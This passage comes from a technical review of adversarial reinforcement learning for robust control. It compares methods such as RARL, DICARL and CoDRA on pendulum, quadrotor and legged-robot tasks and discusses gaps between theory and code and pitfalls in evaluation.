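| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Adversary shares the motors | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

DICARL came first on three tasks and a close second on InvertedPendulum, behind a method that had trained on the test masses. But RARL at its ordinary strength also beat PPO on all four tasks. On every task except Hopper, adding a plain adversary to PPO gained more combinations than adding the constraint to RARL. On the double pendulum, the adversary gained 4.3 combinations and the constraint gained 3.5.

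On Hopper, the constraint gained 18 combinations, three times as many as the adversary alone did. In the force-limit sweep on the pendulums, the constraint also had a larger effect against strong adversaries.

Zhai and colleagues then trained a controller for a quadrotor, an aircraft with four rotors, in a flight simulator that added 10% random noise to the motor signals. DICARL overshot its targets for pitch and roll less than PPO or the method with shared motors did, and it used smaller control signals. All three methods oscillated badly in yaw (rotation about the vertical axis).

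The DICARL network, without further training, flew a real quadrotor through two racing gates with no load, with 63 grams and with 99 grams. The table compares its average tracking errors with those of a PID controller, the standard type in flight control (percentages calculated for this reference).

| Axis | Error with PID | Error with DICARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.360 | 0.221 | 39% lower |
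| Roll | 0.317 | 0.116 | 63% lower |
| Yaw | 0.051 | 0.072 | 40% higher |

The flights show that the policy transferred from simulation to a real quadrotor. They provide little evidence about the constraint's effect, because there were no real flights with RARL or plain PPO to compare against. A quadrotor is underactuated, with four rotors for six degrees of freedom, but this network controlled only the three rates of rotation, which is an easier task.

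### The gap between the theorem and the code

Zhai and colleagues prove that a reinforcement-learning system has a gain of at most λ if a suitable F exists. F must be nonnegative and stay between two fixed positive multiples of the reward. The Lyapunov network meets neither condition because it learns to predict advantages, which average zero and are negative for actions worse than the policy's average.

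In the sum over an episode, the term −2F(end) can add up to 2M to the permitted output if F can fall as low as −M. If F has no lower limit, the bound disappears. Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier proof that learning the Lyapunov function from data does not harm H-infinity policies, but that proof does not help if the network learns a different quantity, however accurately.

Using the reward as the output is a deeper problem. In control theory the output is an error, so smaller is better, but in the pendulum task the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. If the pole stands still and nothing pushes it, the state does not change, so the left side of the inequality is 0 while the right side is −½. The behaviour the task rewards therefore violates the constraint, unless the adversary pushes hard enough to make λ²‖w‖ at least 1.

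The signs in both updates look wrong. The protagonist can lower Δ by choosing a next action with a low F. Since F predicts advantage, this favours actions that look worse than average. The adversary can lower Δ by making ‖w‖ larger, so the formula rewards disturbance, whereas H-infinity control would penalise it. Zhai and colleagues describe the term as restraining updates that lead to instability. To restrain the adversary, the update would have to account for how a disturbance raises F in the next state. If the next state is read from recorded data, only the ‖w‖ term responds directly to the adversary's parameters.

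The theorem can hardly explain DICARL's results unless the code differs from the formulas. The extra term might help by slowing both players down or adding useful noise to their updates. Replacing the Lyapunov network with one trained on an unrelated target would be a simple way to test this.

An earlier method avoided most of these problems by using costs. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines the cost as the distance from the target, so it is never negative and is zero at the target. The Lyapunov network learns the sum of future costs over a fixed number of steps, which is also never negative. The adversary maximises the cost minus η²‖w‖, a penalty that grows with the size of its disturbance w.

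Han and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart and pole with ten random seeds. Training used disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest control force, but the trained controller could recover from sudden pushes of four to six times the largest control force. The other methods almost always let the pole fall under those pushes. The controller also kept the pole up across most of the tested range of cart masses and pole lengths. RARL did better than ordinary SAC when mass and length varied, so a plain adversary again helped on a pendulum.

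Zhai and colleagues chose rewards because Han and colleagues' function draws the system towards a balance point, which suits balancing a pole but not running. Using rewards made DICARL usable on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the method no longer meets the theorem's assumptions.

A direct remedy for a negative F is to penalise it. *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trains the controller and its Lyapunov function together, penalising Lyapunov values that are negative, rise over time, or differ from zero at the balance point. A separate search keeps finding states that violate these conditions and adding them to the training data. The adversary has its own reward, such as a pendulum's squared angle from upright, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

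Even so, Wei and colleagues had to limit the adversary's range by hand. They warn that its disturbances may make training unstable or leave the system with no stable equilibrium.

### A game with a constrained adversary

An experimenter can also constrain the adversary's policy directly. Yu, Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Game-theoretic Approach*, treat robust training as a game in which each player must stay within a set of permitted policies. In the linear-quadratic game with one state variable, they require

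R_wL² < Q,

a limit on the disturbance credit taken from the 2019 proof by Zhang, Yang and Başar. To enforce this, they give the protagonist a Lagrange multiplier. Whenever the adversary breaks the rule, the protagonist can lower its own cost by raising the multiplier, which works like a fine on the adversary.

This rule would have prevented both failures in the earlier scalar example (calculated for this reference). It limits the adversary's gain L to between −0.69 and 0.69. Starting from K = −4.6, the loop factor then rises only to 0.73, well below the edge of stability at 1. Starting from K = −6.6, the protagonist can no longer benefit from instability, because the credit is always smaller than its costs, and its cost again rises to infinity at the edge of stability. But the equilibrium of that game has L = 0.88, which is outside the allowed range, so the protagonist would train against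 a weaker adversary than the one in the H-infinity solution.

Yu and colleagues also changed the update rule. In competitive mirror descent, each player works out its step on the assumption that the opponent is stepping at the same time. In the wind game with cost xy, this gives

x_new = (x − ηy)/(1 + η²) and y_new = (y + ηx)/(1 + η²).

Each round divides the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), whereas ordinary simultaneous steps multiply it by the same number. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to 0.08 after 500 rounds, as it did with the extra-gradient method; larger steps converge faster (calculated for this reference).

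Their experiment used a linear system with two states, a position and a velocity, and estimated the slopes from simulated runs of 15 steps. Two existing methods diverged whenever the step size exceeded 0.00001, while competitive mirror descent stayed stable at larger steps. They started from a stabilising controller and an adversary inside the permitted set, so they did not test the harder case of a protagonist that cannot yet stabilise the system. They left high-dimensional control tasks to future work.

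### Letting training set the price

The energy penalty and the dissipation constraint each need a number chosen in advance, η or λ. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) adjusts η during training instead. Let C be the protagonist's discounted cost and D the discounted sum of squared disturbances. The adversary maximises C − η²D, and η increases when this quantity is positive and decreases when it is negative. η stops changing when η² = C/D, where the penalty per unit of disturbance energy equals the protagonist's current cost per unit of disturbance energy.

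Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that followed three paths in random wind. In wind of up to 20 metres per second, its mean cost on the first path was −5.0, compared with 0.2 for the best of four ordinary methods (lower is better). The ordinary methods had trained only with weak random disturbances, because strong ones kept them from learning to fly reasonably well. Lee and Lee did not compare their method with RARL, so the test cannot show the effect of adding the charge to a learned adversary.

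The negative costs, which arise because the quadrotor received a small bonus at every step, also undermine the rule for η. If C is negative, C − η²D is negative for every η, so the rule keeps lowering η towards zero, where the adversary incurs no penalty.

### The ratio objective

In 2026 Lee and Lee replaced the charge with a ratio. In their method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), the protagonist minimises C/D and the adversary maximises it. Taking the logarithm does not change either player's best choice, and it turns the ratio into a difference:

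ln(C/D) = ln C − ln D.

The slope in the adversary's parameters is therefore

∇C/C − ∇D/D.

The first term is the relative rise in cost and the second is the relative rise in squared disturbance. The adversary gains from a larger push only if the cost grows by a larger proportion than D. If it doubles every push, D quadruples, so it gains only if the cost more than quadruples.

If we ignore the protagonist's indirect influence on D through the states it visits, as Lee and Lee do, its slope is ∇C/C. This is the ordinary slope ∇C with a different step size, so the ratio changes what the adversary learns and affects the protagonist only through the adversary's pushes.

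The adversary's slope can also take the form

(1/C) × [∇C − (C/D)∇D].

The bracketed term is the slope of C minus an energy penalty with weight C/D, the same weight at which the 2025 rule settles. The two methods therefore give the adversary much the same incentive, but the ratio updates the weight immediately and needs no η. While the protagonist fails often, C is high and pushing is heavily penalised. As the protagonist improves, the weight falls and the adversary can push harder.

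The ratio C/D can reward an adversary for doing almost nothing. H-infinity theory assumes the system starts at rest, so there is no cost without a disturbance. Lee and Lee's pendulums start slightly off balance, so the cost C stays above zero even without a push, and C/D grows without limit as the pushes shrink to zero.

The code prevents this by adding 1 to both denominators, which makes the adversary's objective roughly (C + 1)/(D + 1). But this objective still discourages strong pushes. On the double pendulum, the trained protagonist's undisturbed cost is 0.08, which gives a value of 1.08. Suppose a single push at the full limit of 5 toppled the pole at once. The fall would add a penalty of 10 to the cost and the push would add 25 to D, so the value would drop to about 11/26, or 0.42 (calculated for this reference), and the adversary would score higher by not pushing.

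Training follows local gradients at sampled states, so it may never lead the adversary to that result. Exploration noise also adds some force to the adversary's pushes. Lee and Lee report costs and falls but not how hard the trained adversary pushed, so it is unclear how strong an opponent the protagonist still faced at the end of training.

### What CoDRA achieved

Lee and Lee built every method on DDPG and trained each with 20 random seeds, far more than most of the studies above. They then removed the adversary and applied a steady sideways force to the upper pole of the double pendulum. The table shows their method's mean cost and standard deviation across seeds, next to the best of the six other methods at each force.

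| Steady force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | Random forces, 0.91 ± 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | Random forces, 2.54 ± 1.45 |
| 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | RARL, 5.13 ± 1.47 |
| 6 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | RARL, 8.01 ± 0.91 |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's pole fell in 8% of episodes, while the poles of the five main baselines fell in 54% to 100%. The differences at forces up to 4 are far too large to be due to chance. At a force of 6, above the training limit of 5, CoDRA's pole fell in 78% of episodes and its lead over RARL was marginal.

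The most surprising result came from the test with no force, where ordinary DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's. DDPG had trained without pushes, so it should have had no disadvantage there. Many of its runs had probably not learned to balance reliably within the 100,000 training steps, so CoDRA may have both helped the protagonist learn the basic task and made it robust.

The results for the single pendulum were different. The second column below is for a steady force of 6, and the third is for the worst combination of cart and pole masses.

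| Method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no adversary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary sometimes replaces the action | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Adversary's action mixed in | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

RARL had the lowest cost of all seven methods, both with no force applied and at the largest force. Its lead over CoDRA could be chance, since CoDRA's costs varied widely between seeds. But the results show no sign that an adversary limited to a force of 2.5, but not penalised for energy use, harmed the protagonist.

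Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would be most destabilising. That fits the two tasks, but they differ in more than their sensitivity. The double pendulum is the only one where a fall ends the episode and deducts 10 points, and its joints have much less damping. Lee and Lee leave it to future work to explain why the benefit appears where falls end the episode.

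The results for changed masses were also mixed on the double pendulum. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine mass combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for the method in which the adversary sometimes replaces the protagonist's action. Averaged over all nine, CoDRA's lead over training with random forces was small enough to be due to chance.

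### Whether the ratio explains the improvement

To test whether the adversary has to learn, Lee and Lee trained with a random force, redrawn at every step with a standard deviation of 3. On the double pendulum, this beat the other five baselines at forces up to 2, so much of the gain over DDPG does not depend on a learned adversary. CoDRA still did better at every force.

Random forces with the same strength and persistence as the trained adversary's would make a fairer control. If the random forces were not capped, about 40% of them exceeded the adversary's limit on the single pendulum and about 10% exceeded it on the double pendulum (calculated for this reference). Forces that change at random from step to step also tend to cancel out, so they give the protagonist little practice against the steady push used in the test.

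The comparison with RARL has a similar weakness. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but CoDRA updated both players throughout, whereas RARL updated them in alternating blocks of ten episodes. RARL's protagonist was therefore learning in only about half of the episodes. This could account for part of CoDRA's lead on the double pendulum, where 100,000 steps seem to have been barely enough for DDPG. Running RARL's plain reward on CoDRA's schedule would show how much of the lead comes from the ratio.

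## What robustness costs in practice

A controller trained against an adversary may do its task less well when nothing disturbs it, and some training runs may never produce a usable controller. A full account therefore needs to include nominal performance, performance under disturbance, and the share of training runs that produce a usable controller. Most studies report the first two. A mean return can easily hide the third, since a mean of 500 can come from ten runs that each scored 500, or from five that scored 1,000 and five that scored zero.

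### An exact case

The trade-off for extra robustness can be calculated exactly for the one-state linear system on which alternating updates failed. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the equilibrium controller at several attenuation levels γ. Its last column gives the initial values of K from which the double-loop algorithm provably converges. In the first row, which has no adversary, these are all the values that stabilise the undisturbed system.

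| Attenuation level γ | Equilibrium K | Undisturbed cost | Disturbance gain | Guaranteed starting values of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | −5.20 | 32.2 | 1.24 | −8.22 to −3.78 |
| 2 | −5.35 | 32.4 | 1.15 | −7.04 to −4.56 |
| 1.44 | −5.50 | 32.9 | 1.08 | −6.66 to −4.95 |
| 1.1 | −5.73 | 34.3 | 0.99 | −6.29 to −5.46 |
| 0.912 or less | none | – | – | none |

Moving from no adversary to γ = 1.1 lowers the disturbance gain by a fifth, raises the undisturbed cost by 6.5%, and shrinks the range of guaranteed starting values by 81%. Most of this shrinkage has already happened by γ = 2, where the range is 44% smaller but the undisturbed cost is only 0.6% higher. On this system, then, good nominal performance is a poor indicator of whether training has become harder to start. As γ falls towards 0.912, the range narrows towards K = −6, where the undisturbed cost is 15% above its minimum.

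Runs with starting values outside the range may still converge, because the guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The share of runs that succeed also depends on how the experimenter chooses the starting values.

### A benchmark without a new method

Most of the experiments so far come from papers that propose a method, but Glossop, Panerati and colleagues compared existing methods in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022). Their two main tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simulated quadrotor round a vertical circle with a radius of half a metre. They averaged the learning curves over ten runs.

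The adversarial methods converged about as well as PPO did. On the cart and pole, training against a population of adversaries took about as much data as PPO, while RARL needed more. On the quadrotor, PPO and both adversarial methods reached a low tracking error at similar speeds. PPO with domain randomisation, which draws physical quantities such as mass at random during training, did worse there. Its error levelled off well above PPO's, and Glossop and colleagues suspect it was stuck in a local minimum.

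These curves suggest that an adversary does little harm, but a second experiment on the cart and pole shows that the harm depends on the adversary's strength. The table gives the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. "Random taps" are forces on the pole, and the last column is for a system whose physical parameters are 50% larger.

| Training method (adversary's scale) | Undisturbed | Random taps | Parameters × 1.5 |
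|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no adversary | 0.2 | 20.1 | 17.6 |
| RARL (0.01) | 0.5 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| RARL (0.1) | 4.7 | 21.7 | 18.0 |
| RARL (0.5) | 3.0 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| RARL (1.0) | 6.8 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Population (0.01) | 0.2 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Population (1.0) | 0.2 | 19.5 | 17.4 |

At a scale of 0.5, RARL cut the error under taps by 60% and the error with changed parameters by two thirds, but its undisturbed error was 14 times PPO's. At 0.1, its undisturbed error was similarly high, with no gain in robustness. The near-zero errors in the learning curves would fit an adversary at the weak end of this range. The reward may also have helped to prevent a collapse. At every step it was between 0 and 1, depending on the distance from the goal, so the protagonist could learn even when the pole was falling.

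Population training had almost no drawbacks but achieved little. Its adversaries altered the protagonist's actions, and ordinary PPO already coped with mild noise in those actions. PPO's error was 0.197 with the noise and 0.215 without it. RARL's adversary pushed the pole, which Glossop and colleagues consider harder to stabilise against.

The RARL errors do not rise steadily with the adversary's scale, and the table does not report the spread across runs. An undisturbed error of 6.8 could mean that every run produced a sloppy controller, or that some runs balanced well and others failed completely. In the second case an engineer could discard the failures and use the good controllers, but in the first there would be none to use.

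Domain randomisation did better than either on the cart and pole. In a separate set of runs, where plain PPO scored about the same as above, PPO trained with widely varying pole lengths and masses had errors of 0.3 undisturbed, 1.5 under taps and 0.2 with parameters scaled by 1.5. The scaled parameters lay within its training range, which gave it an advantage on that test, but it had never trained against taps.

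### Random disturbances can spoil training too

An untrained policy is fragile under any disturbance, including random noise. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO on the cart-pole task with random noise in the forces, the actions or the observations. Policies trained without noise nearly always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noisy forces helped slightly in the noisiest tests, but this benefit shrank as they lengthened training to two million steps.

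Lee and Lee had the same trouble with strong random wind on a quadrotor, and *Learning a Unified Policy for Position and Force Control in Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports it for a legged robot with an arm. Early disturbances made training hard because the robot struggled to balance under its first policies, so training added random forces only after it could walk and reach. The reward dropped when the forces began. Walking then recovered, but the reward for reaching settled slightly below its earlier level.

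Adversarial training is therefore unstable partly because any strong disturbance destabilises training. To measure how much the learning adversary adds, experimenters have to compare adversarial training with training under random disturbances of similar strength, as several recent robot studies have done.

### Walking robots

In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy for TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall, for 1,000 iterations without an adversary. They then trained the adversary for 200 iterations with the policy frozen, followed by the policy for 200 with the adversary frozen, and ran this cycle five times. The adversary pushed the robot's feet and altered its speed commands and its reading of the direction of gravity. They trained a comparison policy with only random pushes and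 random physical parameters.

In simulation, they applied steady pushes of up to 30 newtons to the torso and stopped each test after ten seconds. The average time before a fall rose from 8.48 seconds with random disturbances to 9.71 seconds with the adversary. The robot succeeded in 73 runs out of 100 instead of 12 under the strongest random changes to its commands, but in 98 instead of 100 under the mildest.

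The adversarially trained policy followed commands more accurately than the comparison policy in five of six tests without disturbances. But it used slightly more motor torque, by 5% to 12% (calculated for this reference), in the five tests where neither policy fell. The adversarial cycles also gave it another 1,000 training iterations. If the comparison policy did not get the same, some of the gain may come from longer training.

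Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the best hardware evidence in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They fine-tuned a pretrained walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, against an attacker that could disturb its observations, actions, motor gains and joint torques. The comparison policy was trained with random disturbances of the same kinds and within the same limits, so the two policies differ mainly in how the disturbances were chosen. They then tested each policy 20 times on each real terrain.

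| Terrain | Random disturbances | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all terrains, the totals are 90 successes out of 100 against 64, a gap far too large to be explained by chance in the individual attempts. But repeated attempts measure how reliable a finished policy is, not how often training would produce one as good. The policy could also already walk when the adversary was added, so the experiment avoids the stage of training at which an adversary is most dangerous.

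The attacker received a fixed penalty for every step on which it attacked. It learned not to attack on flat ground and to attack as the robot reached the stairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against an attacker that acted at every step. When the attacks were stronger, those policies performed worse without disturbances than policies trained with random disturbances. Training against the selective attacker reduced undisturbed performance much less. If the penalty was too high, the attacks became so rare that the policy gained little from them.

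Some of this benefit may be available without training an opponent. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) disturbed the joints of TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid, with the output of a small neural network whose weights were redrawn at random for every episode and never trained. They reason that changing a robot's mass or friction in a simulator amounts to adding a torque at each joint, but only in forms that the simulator's equations allow. A random network can produce many other forms, such as the odd friction of a real gearbox. The critic received the disturbance as an input so that it could still estimate values correctly.

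Cha and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing ones, including domain randomisation, in simulation and on the real robot. They did not compare it with a learned adversary, which would be more informative because a random network also responds to the robot's state but is not trained towards any objective.

### Flying robots

In *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing*, Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues (2026) simulated a ship-mounted robotic arm that catches a quadrotor in the air. They trained ten policies in random wind and ten against an adversary that controlled the wind. They introduced wind only after the quadrotor and the arm had learned to meet in calm air, and training moved back a stage if the success rate fell too far. In the adversarial runs, the simulator also adjusted the turbulence to keep the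 adversary winning about 30% of the time.

With these restraints, the adversary did not slow convergence. Runs with the adversary reached the final stage after 108 million steps on average, compared with 114 million for runs with random wind. Afterwards the crash rate jumped twice, apparently as the adversary learned new tactics, and came back down both times. The table gives the median success rate of the finished policies. Training covered conditions up to sea state 5.

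| Sea state | Random wind | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 8 | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 60.0% |

Adversarial training made no real difference to the quadrotor in familiar conditions but helped it considerably in the worst ones. The tests used the same kind of random wind that the comparison policies had trained in, which should have favoured those policies. However, the adversarially trained quadrotor took two or three seconds longer to land.

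It is less clear how much of the gain came from having an opponent that learns. The random wind had a fixed strength at each stage, while the turbulence in the adversarial runs adapted to the policy. Policies trained only at sea state 4, with neither a curriculum nor an adversary, had median results between those of the adversarial and random-wind runs in the harsher seas, so the random-wind curriculum was not a very strong baseline.

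Simple random wind may be enough to train a robust policy for a quadrotor that only has to hover. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained PPO policies in five kinds of simulated wind, from still air to detailed simulations of the atmosphere, and tested each policy in all five. None of the winds was a learned adversary. Training in simple random gusts, which took the least computation to simulate of the structured winds, gave the best policy in every test. The ranking held on a second quadrotor that weighs only 27 grams. The study also tested a conventional controller, which was tuned once and never crashed.

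Huang concludes that control authority, rather than the realism of the wind, limits robustness. The same limit applies to adversaries in the pole model, where no amount of training helps once the disturbance is nearly as strong as the motors.

### Altered observations

Another group of methods defends against false observations. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks on observations from attacks on the dynamics. An attack on the observations doesn't change the robot's physics, so the best action stays the same and only the situation becomes harder to identify.

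In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to argue that robustness need not reduce nominal performance. They prove that if no permitted alteration makes a different action look best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one. They add that states where this condition fails are very rare in complex tasks.

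A balancing task may be an exception. Which way to push a nearly upright pole depends on a tiny lean, so a small error in the observed angle can reverse the best action, and a well-controlled pole is nearly always close to upright. The theorem also doesn't cover physical forces. In the scalar example, a disturbance changes the best controller from K = −5.20 to K = −5.73 at γ = 1.1, so some loss of nominal performance is unavoidable.

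Even when a good policy exists, it can be hard to learn. When Glossop and colleagues added noise to the observations during training on the cart-pole task, the average return fell suddenly to nearly zero. The noise was random, so an adversary did not cause this instability either.

### How a test can hide the cost

Failures are easiest to miss when there are few runs. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the 95% confidence level, after different numbers of runs with no failures.

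| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Many published comparisons use only five seeds. The 2017 RARL paper's table of returns from 50 runs per task has a worse problem, because it reports only the best run. A method that failed in nine runs out of ten would still have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one good policy in 50 runs, and such a table would leave out the failures.

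In their main experiments, Glossop and colleagues divided each episode's return by its length, which can hide falls. A pole that stays close to upright for 50 steps and then drops can score almost as well as one that stays up for all 250. They had to replay some of the tests to see that RARL and population training failed more often than PPO and SAC under a sawtooth-shaped disturbance.

Tests with altered masses, like the one in the force-limit sweep of Zhai and colleagues, are useful, but they don't target the moments when the robot is weakest. On the simulated G1, the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of tests under random disturbances but in none against the learned attacker with the same limits. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 95.7% of tests against the attacker, though this result would be less impressive if the policy had already trained against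 that attacker.

The remedy is to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it, which can expose weaknesses that the original adversary misses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), the controller of a simulated four-legged robot was fine-tuned against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction, and it became more robust to those pushes. A new adversary, trained to push in both directions, then toppled the robot from the side that the first had never used.

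### When random disturbances do as well

A learned adversary can time its pushes and sustain them. Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed to the left ten times in a row. If the simulator picks left or right at random at every step, the chance that any given step begins such a run is 1 in 1,024. If it picks one direction and holds it for the whole episode, the chance is 1 in 2 (calculated for this reference). An adversary therefore has a large advantage over noise that changes at every step, but a much smaller one over a steady random force. Huang's gusts are closer to the steady force because they last for many steps, as is a random network like TOCABI's, which keeps pushing in the same direction while the robot stays in a similar state.

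An adversary's timing is harder to imitate with random disturbances. A random disturbance of moderate strength will seldom coincide with the moment a humanoid lifts its foot onto a stair, and the G1 results suggest that training against attacks at such moments helps considerably. Nguyen and colleagues found a comparable benefit only in seas rougher than those in training. On simpler machines, or in conditions the designer can list in advance, random variation has often worked as well as the adversary or better, as it did on the cart and pole of Glossop and colleagues and on two of the three robots that Vinitsky and colleagues tested. However, it failed on the benchmark's quadrotor and on the double pendulum of Zhai and colleagues.

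In all three robot studies that found a benefit, the protagonist could already do the basic task when the adversary was introduced. These results show that a learned adversary can improve a competent policy, but they don't support introducing the adversary at the first iteration, as the original RARL scheme does.
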